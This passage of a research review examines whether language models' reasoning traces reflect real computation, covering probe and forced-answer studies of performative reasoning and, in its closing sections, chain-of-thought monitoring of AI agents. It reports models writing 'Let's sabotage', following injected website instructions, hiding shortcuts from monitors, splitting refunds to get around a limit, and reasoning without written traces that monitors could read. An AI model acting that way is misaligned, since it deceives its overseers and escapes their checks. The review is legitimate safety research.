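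Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls, and it solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. They conclude that a trace's length reflects how familiar the problem is rather than how much computation it needs.

The empty grids are a clever test because they are easy but unfamiliar, and easy problems are usually familiar. But the model failed on them 95% of the time, so the length of its traces may only show how long it searched without making progress. It also solved almost none of the scattered-wall mazes. The results show that trace length is a poor guide to difficulty on problems outside a model's competence. They leave open whether length tracks difficulty on problems the model can solve.

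Large models can do much more, so they offer a partial comparison. After Li, Cao and colleagues trained their model on unaltered traces, it wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on the easiest set and 16,000 on the hardest. This fits the idea that models write more when they need to, but the hardest problems may also have been the least familiar. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, however long its trace was, and almost always failed above twelve digits. On several competition problems, its accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Extra length seems to help only with problems of intermediate difficulty, which the model can solve but not reliably.

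### Where the ability comes from

Training on traces that continue past the first answer can improve a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues cut training traces after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, and kept the total amount of text the same. Two models scored about 4 points higher on average when trained on the longest versions than when trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem. Traces in which a check fixed a mistake were no more useful for training than traces in which every check confirmed the answer.

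A model may also need to have the right habits before reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small base models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. From the start, Qwen had often checked its work and backtracked, which Llama had rarely done.

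Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when all the examples reached wrong answers. When the examples had an empty trace, or meaningless filler of the same length, it scored about 30% to 35%. Extra text alone was not enough here, unlike in the small maze models. The wrong examples could still teach a useful way of searching, and reinforcement learning then favoured searches that ended in a right answer.

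Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It kept the method without the conventional words, which is hard to explain if those words were what helped it reach the answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues found that models can learn to write long traces with relatively little training. With 17,000 examples from R1, their model's score on a 2024 competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, and adjusting less than 5% of its parameters worked about as well as adjusting them all. On another set of problems, trained models did about as well as the original models did when given 2 to 16 attempts and credited if any attempt was correct. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of that set even with eight attempts, gained very little from the training. This suggests that the training mostly made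 models better at finding answers they could already reach in several attempts.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests a similar idea by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base. The researchers sorted the reasoning model's steps into types using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler recurring components. They then had the base model write the text while they nudged its activations towards particular types of step, guided by the reasoning model. If this closes most of the accuracy gap between the two models, the base model could already carry out the steps and mainly needed to learn when to use them. How much of the gap closed depended heavily on whether the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning or distillation, and the researchers conclude that the two methods teach fundamentally different things. This difference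 could also explain why the performance of Wang and colleagues' distilled models fell more when they lost their usual words.

With enough practice on one task, a model may not need the trace at all. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* that traces grew longer as models learned a task, then shrank once accuracy levelled off, and that the trained models did about as well without a trace. They compare this to a person who no longer has to think through a familiar skill. The evidence is thin, because they present the results only as graphs and their lists of models are inconsistent. They also found that performance on other tasks fell as the traces shrank, so the models may have been losing a general method while memorizing a particular task.

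## How can performative reasoning be detected?

A model that can answer without a trace may still write a long one. Its reasoning is performative if the text reads as though the model is still deciding when its answer is already fixed. Researchers test for this by stopping a trace partway through and checking which answer the model would give at that point, because the wording alone can't reveal it.

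Performative reasoning is easy to confuse with a false explanation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) took questions that a model had got wrong and added a hint in which an unsure user suggests the right answer. It kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its trace. Such a trace misleads readers about why the model chose its answer, while a performative trace misleads them about when it did so. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model could follow a hint without admitting it and still be undecided until the last line, or settle on an answer at once and then give honest reasons for it.

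A step that leaves the answer unchanged isn't necessarily performative either. If a model has reached an answer of 10 packs and checks it by multiplying 10 by 12, the answer stays at 10, but the model might have changed it if the product had been too small.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer. The researchers tried to predict the model's final choice from the trace up to a given point, in three ways.

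One was a probe that learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their activations. On new MMLU questions, it predicted R1's final choice 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, so the answer doesn't seem to be readable at every token. Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels, which did no better than chance. They conclude that the successful probe was reading R1's answer, not computing its own. This control is weak, since no probe could learn right answers from random labels.

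In another method, forced answering, the researchers ended the trace, began the answer for the model, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter.

The remaining method used a reader model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question and the text so far. It was told not to solve the question, not to count a neutral review of the options as evidence, and to answer "N/A" if the text didn't yet lean towards an option.

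On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were very accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To summarise this, Boppana and colleagues define a performativity rate:

performativity rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy |

They smooth the two accuracy curves, compare their slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace, and average the results. Suppose that over an easy trace the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% and the reader's from 25% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.70, so the rate is 0.55. If both rise by 60 points on a hard question, the rate is 0. These are the measured rates, including a version with forced answering in place of the probe:

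| Model and questions | Probe and reader model | Forced answering and reader model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's traces fit the conclusion that models reason performatively on easy questions and genuinely on hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B's traces fit it less well, because its rate of performative reasoning on hard questions is still more than half its rate on easy ones. The MMLU probe, reused on GPQA-Diamond, was less accurate for GPT-OSS-120B (51%) than for R1 (68%), but forced answering, which doesn't depend on the probe, gave a similar result.

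The rate would be zero if the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the reader from beginning to end, because the slopes would be equal, even though the reasoning would be performative throughout. The rate also depends on the reader's caution. Some of the reader's delay comes from its instructions to say "N/A" when in doubt, so a reader more willing to guess would make the same traces look less performative.

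Individual traces show the difference more clearly. One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90% to one option before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe came to give a high probability to the Python 2 answer. At step 38, R1 noted that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different option.

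Model size also matters. Among R1 and the models distilled from it, the answer could generally be decoded with probes earlier in the traces of larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work through a question that R1 can answer from memory. Similarly, in nearly all the small models that Sullivan and Koller had trained on school arithmetic, the probability of the final answer rose as the model processed more of its own trace, as expected if the model was using the trace.

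### Doubt when the answer is settled

If "wait" and "hmm" were purely theatrical, models should write them just as often when they are sure. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark inflection points, meaning steps at which the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. In the abstract of *Reasoning Theater* they write that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift in belief. The paper's own figures are less dramatic. Boppana and colleagues separated out the traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 90% from the start and never dropped below that, then counted inflection points per step:

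| Inflection points per step, MMLU | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: reconsidering | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-R1: sudden realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1: backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1: total | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B: total | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The rate is about twice as high in the less confident traces. The overall rate for R1, 0.038, makes it possible to estimate how many inflection points occurred when the model seemed sure. If a share s of all steps came from confident traces, then

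0.020 × s + 0.045 × (1 − s) = 0.038

so s is 0.28, and confident traces contained about 0.28 × 0.020 ÷ 0.038, or 15%, of R1's inflection points. The same calculation gives about 10% for GPT-OSS-120B. These are minorities, but R1 still expressed roughly one in seven of its doubts and realisations in traces where the probe never wavered.

The table doesn't compare traces with and without a shift in belief, either. A trace in which the probe stayed at 80% throughout would count among the others. The comparison also doesn't rule out habit. Hard questions probably make models less confident, and a model that has learned to hedge when a question looks hard would produce the same table, even if its hedges never coincided with a shift in belief.

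Timing is a better test of whether a "wait" reflects a real change of mind, but the results were inconsistent. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, and checked whether an inflection point, such as a "wait", followed within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a jump as otherwise, and GPT-OSS-120B did so after 59% of jumps, compared with 35% of the time without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS-120B. The results also changed considerably with the jump size and the number of steps allowed. The evidence therefore supports a link between expressed doubt and the model's uncertainty over a whole trace, but not the stronger claim that a particular "wait" marks the moment when the model changes its mind.

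### What a probe might be reading

Activations could contain information about an answer because the model has decided on it, or because the model is about to write it for another reason, such as to rule it out.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated these possibilities with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. It examined a small Qwen model's activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, before it had named the right one. A probe could tell from these activations which candidate was coming next 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. A probe trained on the final answer got 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token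 before.

This objection is serious for probes in general but weaker against *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues also tested a different Qwen model on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, using a probe that read the whole trace so far. In this set-up, which is closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. Forced answering also supports early commitment on MMLU, and it doesn't rely on a probe because it makes the model produce an answer.

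Forced answering has its own weakness. A model that has just written "so 9 packs" may answer 9 when interrupted only because 9 is the last number in the text. Boppana and colleagues suspect something like this in two of the distilled models, whose forced answers got worse in the second half of the trace while the probes improved.

Near the end of a trace, a probe may just pick up what the model has already written. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns about this and also describes a model whose decision seems to form late. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than a text-only method, scoring between 0.64 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the end of the trace, it scored 0.976. Probes therefore don't find early commitment in every model, though the jump at the end could come from either a late decision or the text already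 written.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to look for the sentence at which a model makes up its mind. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the change that sentence brings is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ.

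The pencil trace has six steps, and its slip ("so 9 packs") could be real or performed. Here are invented confidences for both cases:

| Text so far ends with | Performed slip: forced answer and confidence | Change | Real slip: forced answer and confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 13 packs, 0.20 | | 13 packs, 0.20 | |
| 1. Restating | 13 packs, 0.22 | +0.02 | 13 packs, 0.22 | +0.02 |
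| 2. Planning | 13 packs, 0.30 | +0.08 | 13 packs, 0.30 | +0.08 |
| 3. Calculating, "so 9 packs" | 10 packs, 0.90 | **+0.60** | 9 packs, 0.62 | +0.32 |
| 4. Doubting | 10 packs, 0.91 | +0.01 | 9 packs, 0.45 | −0.17 |
| 5. Checking | 10 packs, 0.96 | +0.05 | 10 packs, 0.95 | **+0.50** |
| 6. Answering | 10 packs, 0.97 | +0.01 | 10 packs, 0.97 | +0.02 |

If the slip is performed, the boundary falls at step 3, and the model has settled before the doubt and the check. If the slip is real, the boundary falls at step 5, and the check produces the answer. Scalena and colleagues would call the 9 in a real slip a mid-guess, a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is more than halfway from its starting level to its final one.

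The formula tracks whichever answer is leading, so a sudden, very confident mistake could produce the largest jump. Scalena and colleagues checked for this in one model's competition mathematics traces. In all the traces they kept, the answer the model was forced to give at the boundary matched its final answer.

They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. The shift was usually abrupt. In the traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote for 500 mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The timing varied considerably between models. The shift came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Google's Gemma 4, depending on the set of problems, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. In the most extreme case, 87% of the text came after the answer had stabilised.

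The text before the boundary looks like real problem-solving. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when they included a mid-guess and 306 when they didn't. When the model attempted the same problem several times, it repeated most of its mid-guesses. Producing slips because traces usually contain them would not obviously explain why the same wrong answers recurred.

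Words of doubt don't help a reader find the boundary. Scalena and colleagues counted the sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words, and the proportions were similar before and after the boundary. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the models. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems did better. They usually detected the boundary on other kinds of problem too, but they identified the exact sentence in at most 27% of traces and often fired some way after it.

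### Is the corruption test fair?

To confirm that the text after the boundary does little, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a 2025 mathematics competition, adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. Then they forced an answer and recorded how often it stayed the same:

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary, with the later text deleted | After the boundary, with the earlier text intact |
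|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is uneven. Altering the later text left the model able to read the correct working that had led it to the answer. Altering the earlier text also involved deleting everything after it, including any passage that restated the correct numbers or would have exposed the error. Deleting the later text did no harm when the numbers were correct, but it may do harm when they are wrong, because that is when a check is useful. A fairer test would keep the later text when altering the earlier numbers, and would alter the same number of digits in the earlier and later text.

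The right-hand column also shows that 28% of the answers changed when half of the numbers in the later text were altered. This suggests that the later text can affect the answer, even if the model rarely needs it. It doesn't prove that the original text was useful, since a model may simply copy a wrong number from the end of a trace. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without causing it, but note that these steps might still calibrate the model's confidence or help it with a follow-up question.

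### How much comes after the answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and looked for the last time the answer changed. These forced answers often change only briefly, and Qwen3-4B's changed about seven times on average on problems with numerical answers. Counting only changes that lasted for several sentences reduced that average to fewer than two. By this stricter count, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

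The 32% figure combines very different tasks. The model's answer changed in about 1% of queries when it had to choose a software tool, and in about 76% when it had to solve a numerical problem, so the paper's title fits tool choice much better than mathematics. Smoothing out brief changes in the answer is a reasonable way to find a stable decision, but it could also hide a real but brief shift toward another answer.

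In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the text and activations of nine open models at each reasoning step on seven sets of problems. They used a logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its activations to show which token they make most likely. They checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two checks agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the probability of the correct answer had barely changed since the previous step. The researchers call these "confabulated steps" and describe them as text that continues after the model has settled on an answer.

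Their definition is broader than that description. It requires a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02, but not a high probability. A step still counts if the trace names the correct option while listing the choices and the lens keeps giving that option a low probability. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens had not settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. So 58.0% isn't an estimate of how often models keep writing after deciding early.

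Their replacement experiment is more convincing. In 1,733 traces, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. The confabulated steps therefore contributed less than others. The small loss from replacing any step also shows that a single step is rarely indispensable.

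### Difficulty or model family?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty. Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the model, because average agreement did not differ reliably between their four main models but differed greatly between sets of problems.

The studies selected their traces differently. Scalena and colleagues wanted cases where the trace had improved the answer, so they dropped traces for questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. Removing them narrows the range of difficulty, so differences between models can account for more of the variation in the results.

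Averages can also hide differences between models. In Li, Yang and colleagues' results, the four main models had similar average agreement over all seven sets, but agreement on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 to 92% for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

Datta and colleagues' figures suggest how both sides could be right. They tested Qwen3 models of four sizes, and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. These are the ranges across those six, before smoothing:

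| Task | Traces in which the answer never changed | Share of text after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical problems | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

Whether the answer changes depends mostly on the task, but how much the model writes after the last change varies at least as much between models as between tasks. For search queries, all the Qwen3 models wrote between 45% and 65% of their text after the last change, while gpt-oss-20b wrote less than 20%. The performativity rate depends on what a model can already answer at the start, so it mostly reflects the task. The relative position of the commitment boundary depends on how much a model writes afterwards, so a model that tends to check its answer at length will have an early boundary even on hard problems. One interpretation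 is that a model has something to work out only when the task is hard enough, and that its training determines how much it writes after it has finished.

However, the share of text that comes after the last change in the model's answer doesn't vary with difficulty in a simple way. Datta and colleagues also tried three harder sets of questions. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, where the model was right 73% of the time, the share was 16%. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right only 5% of the time, the share was 50%. A model may settle early because it has found the right answer or because it can't improve on a bad guess.

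### A check that finds nothing wrong

The most important objection to all four studies is that a check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged. If the first answer is usually right, most checks will find no error, however carefully the model carries them out. Forced answering and probes give the same result before and after such a check. They can show that the model had a stable answer, but not that it would have kept that answer if the check had found an error.

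Li, Yang and colleagues try to meet this objection. They examined 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces and found that the model's preferred answer never changed during any of them. They argue that real verification would have changed the answer at least occasionally. But they had selected these steps because the answer's probability hardly moved during them, so the sample would have excluded any check that found a mistake and changed the answer.

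Scalena and colleagues' corruption test doesn't settle the matter either. Testing a check requires putting an error in the work it examines and then letting the model carry out the check. In one half of their experiment, they altered the check but left the work intact, and in the other, they altered the work but deleted the check.

The test that is missing would start from traces that have reached a correct answer and are about to check it. A researcher would copy each trace, plant an error that makes the written answer wrong, and have the model continue from both versions. In each version the model would sometimes have to answer at once and sometimes be free to check first. The results might look like this invented example, with 100 traces in each cell:

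| Right answers out of 100 | Answers at once | Checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 95 | 95 |
| Traces with a planted error | 20 | 80 |

In the original traces, the check appears useless. In the altered ones, it prevents 60 wrong answers, so it is a real check, though there is usually no error for it to find. Values of 20 and 22 in the bottom row would mean that the check was performative, while 80 and 80 would mean that the model was recovering from the error without needing to write a check.

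The researcher also needs a rule for what counts as a check. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) offers a sensible one. The step must aim to judge whether an earlier result is right, and it must do something to find out, such as recalculating or trying a test case. "Wait, yes, 10 packs is fine" would fail the second condition.

None of the four studies ran this test, but others have planted errors earlier in the working, as Kou and colleagues did to see whether "wait" follows a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct trace, cut the trace there and let the model continue. The model could carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it in the text, or reach the right answer without mentioning it. It corrected the error in 27% of continuations.

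Silent recovery, in which a model reaches the right answer without correcting an error in its trace, can be very common. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on school arithmetic with a planted error, models from the R1 family recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and explicitly corrected the error in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered by openly backtracking in 43% of the arithmetic cases and 82% of the cases from a harder set. So the lack of a correction in an R1 model's trace doesn't show that the model failed to detect the error. This is almost the reverse of performative reasoning, since the model seems to do something useful that its text leaves out.

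Planting errors in a model's reasoning usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, so models don't simply ignore what they have written. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model except R1 became noticeably less accurate, although all of them sometimes recovered. They included ordinary models, one of which wrote "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4% but had no effect on the largest Qwen3 model.

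Prompting a model to check its reasoning gives mixed results. Li, Yang and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces for 40 questions from each dataset. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0% to 40%, but 0% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the extra text may mainly have helped the model give a usable answer. Its accuracy on a set of logic problems fell from 87.5% to 65%.

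Wrong sums are easy to plant and score, but a good test would also plant errors that leave every equation true, because many real failures contain no wrong sums. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1% of a model's failed traces on mathematics problems had no false equation. For example, a model could leave a teacher's 35 pencils out of the calculation, correctly compute 150 ÷ 12 = 12.5, and answer 13 packs. Repeating the arithmetic would turn up nothing to correct, so the model would have to go back to the question to catch the error.

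## What does this mean for monitoring AI systems by their reasoning?

A company that lets an AI agent write code or handle payments can have a second model read the agent's trace while it works. If the trace suggests misconduct, the company can block the action, substitute a safer one or ask a person to review it. Korbak and colleagues make the best-known case for this kind of monitoring. They cite models that wrote "Let's sabotage", or that said they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Traces can also reveal that a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, or that it has realised it is being tested.

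### Two reasons to expect informative traces

The first reason is that models can't work through a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps without writing some of it down. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would likely require reasoning this long.

The second is that models tend to write out their plans even when they don't need to. An ordinary model asked to think step by step is under pressure to make its reasoning look helpful and harmless, because training shaped all its output that way. A reasoning model trained on outcome rewards is under less of this pressure because nothing scores its trace directly, so the trace can contain plans that would lose reward if they appeared in the answer.

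The three explanations of the shared form affect these reasons differently. If the task requires the form, the need to write is a good basis for monitoring hard tasks but is of little use on questions a model can answer before it starts writing. Under the copying explanation, that need remains, since a model may have learned its phrasing from other traces and still need to write the 115 in the pencil problem. But the tendency to announce intentions becomes less dependable, because a habit learned from examples can disappear when the examples change. The reward explanation makes that tendency even less dependable. Google's accidental penalty, for instance, made a model mention its shortcuts less often but did not make it take fewer.

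Copying also helps the case for monitoring, because it makes traces readable. The need to write guarantees that certain information is somewhere in the text, but not that anyone can read it. Korbak and colleagues attribute the readability of traces to pretraining, which gave models a strong habit of using language roughly as people do. Monitoring therefore depends on both the need to write and this learned habit.

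Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much each reason has contributed to monitoring's success so far. A model hardly needs to write "Let's hack" to hack, so the behavior in their most striking examples seems to come from habit.

### Useful without being faithful

An overseer can learn what a model is doing from its reasoning trace even when the trace gives the wrong reason for it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore treats monitorability as a matter of the model's actions, not the process behind them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, does the same in its *Technical primer* (2026).

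Suppose an agent is allowed to approve refunds of up to $100, and its trace reads, "The customer wants $180, so I'll enter it as two refunds of $90 to save time." The model may have chosen two refunds before it wrote anything, for reasons unrelated to saving time. The trace would then be unfaithful, but a monitor reading it could still stop the second refund.

Some researchers don't separate a trace's faithfulness from its usefulness for catching misbehavior. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define monitorability as how faithfully and informatively a trace reflects the model's internal computation. A model could improve by this definition without its misbehavior becoming easier to catch.

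Researchers measure monitorability, as OpenAI and AISI define it, by collecting cases in which they know what the model did and counting the monitor's hits and false alarms. How good these figures must be depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when having the model try again takes few resources.

Anwar and colleagues describe three ways monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the information the monitor needs, it may contain that information in a form nobody can understand, or it may state it clearly and the monitor may still draw the wrong conclusion. The third is a failure of the reader, and two studies suggest that readers have difficulty interpreting traces.

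### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important a step looks with how much it changes the outcome. They measured the change with a version of the advantage used in reinforcement learning, applied to one step instead of a whole trace:

advantage of a step = chance of the final answer just after the step − chance of it just before

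Du and colleagues estimated each chance by having the model continue from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. Suppose that in the pencil trace, 30 of the 50 continuations starting just before "Wait, 9 packs might not be enough" reached 10 packs, and 48 of the 50 starting just after it did. The step's advantage would be 0.96 − 0.60, or +0.36. They called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% sure that it had moved the chance by more than 0.10 in either direction.

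In a trace for a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up and should check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching the answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues say the two steps look equally important. An attentive reader might notice that the second names something specific to check, but few readers would guess that the difference was so large.

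Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the traces of a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, and even fewer were with the mode on. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps from the text. Without special training, even the best did far worse than the noise in the measurements would allow. Fine-tuning helped, but mostly on traces that ended in wrong answers. When the fine-tuned judges picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, the results on familiar kinds of problem were:

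| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Approximate limit set by noise | 61% | 72% |
| Expected from random picks | 2% | 2% |

The better result for wrong answers is less impressive than it looks because the consequential step in those traces was often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to find.

In traces with correct answers, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were among the most likely to be consequential. This agrees with Bogdan and colleagues' resampling results and counts against dismissing all such text as decoration. But when about one step in fifty is consequential, even a type of step that is several times more likely than average to be consequential will usually have no effect.

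A step with no advantage can still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model working through a logical expression. The model needs the value of each part, but it would work out that value in any continuation, so writing it down doesn't change the chance of success. In the pencil trace, 150 − 35 = 115 would probably have an advantage near zero for the same reason. If a judge marked that step as important, its rating would conflict with this measure, even though the calculation needs the step.

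The same point affects one of the paper's broader claims. Turning on reasoning mode in the small Qwen3 model raised the share of traces in which success was more likely than not from the first step onward, from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began. But each continuation included the rest of the trace, so the model may still have needed that reasoning to succeed, just as someone who always gets long division right on paper still needs the paper.

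The measure can be more informative when researchers compare answers to the original question with answers to a changed version. Du and colleagues gave the Qwen3 model 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. Without the cue, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, although the model still wrote out its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues tried a cue with a small GPT-oss model on questions from the same collection, the share rose from 15% to 24%, which could be due to chance. A fall in one model therefore does not mean that another will show a similar fall.

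### Does a detailed account win approval?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that thorough-looking traces made five language models less trusting as overseers, though one might expect the reverse. Each model judged whether an assistant had recommended a restaurant that met all of a user's criteria. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a wrong one that broke a single criterion, and a customer review that exposed the error was always visible.

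The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the accompanying account. The overseer saw no account, a four-step summary, a walk through every criterion, or a longer version that included a claim to have double-checked the criterion in question. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false.

The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever the account said. What changed was how often they rejected correct ones:

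| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

The overseers' ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones stayed about the same (d′ was 2.4 without an account and 2.7 with the longest), but they needed less evidence of a fault before rejecting a recommendation. Averaged over all five, a detailed account cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero and raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If correct and wrong recommendations are equally common, that is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm (0.21 ÷ 0.014).

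About 60% of the false alarms happened because the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint, but the three more susceptible models still rejected more correct work as the account grew longer. Their stated reasons suggest that a detailed account gives an overseer more claims to confirm, and that some overseers treat an unconfirmed claim as false. The worst-affected model's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

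The experiment shows that conventional claims of diligence can change a verdict even when the work and the evidence are identical. Anyone who adds traces to an automated review should therefore check how often the reviewer rejects good work, as well as how often it catches bad work. The experiment included no human overseers, and its accounts were templates that the researchers wrote, so it doesn't show how overseers respond to real reasoning traces. It also can't show whether a trace could distract an overseer from a hard-to-see error.

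### How much can models do without a trace?

The argument that models need to write out their reasoning applies only to tasks they can't do in their activations alone, and that set is shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

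A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results of a test in which models had to answer mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems solved by any model tested earlier would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not measurements of how long the models took.

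The test means that a monitor can no longer assume that a problem as hard as a 40-minute mathematics problem forces a model to show its reasoning. Planning a cyberattack for 40 minutes is a different kind of task, since it may involve reading files, waiting for results and changing course. The test also doesn't show that Astra leaves out its working when it is free to write. Most experiments on how traces help used much weaker models, so they probably overstate how much today's best models need traces.

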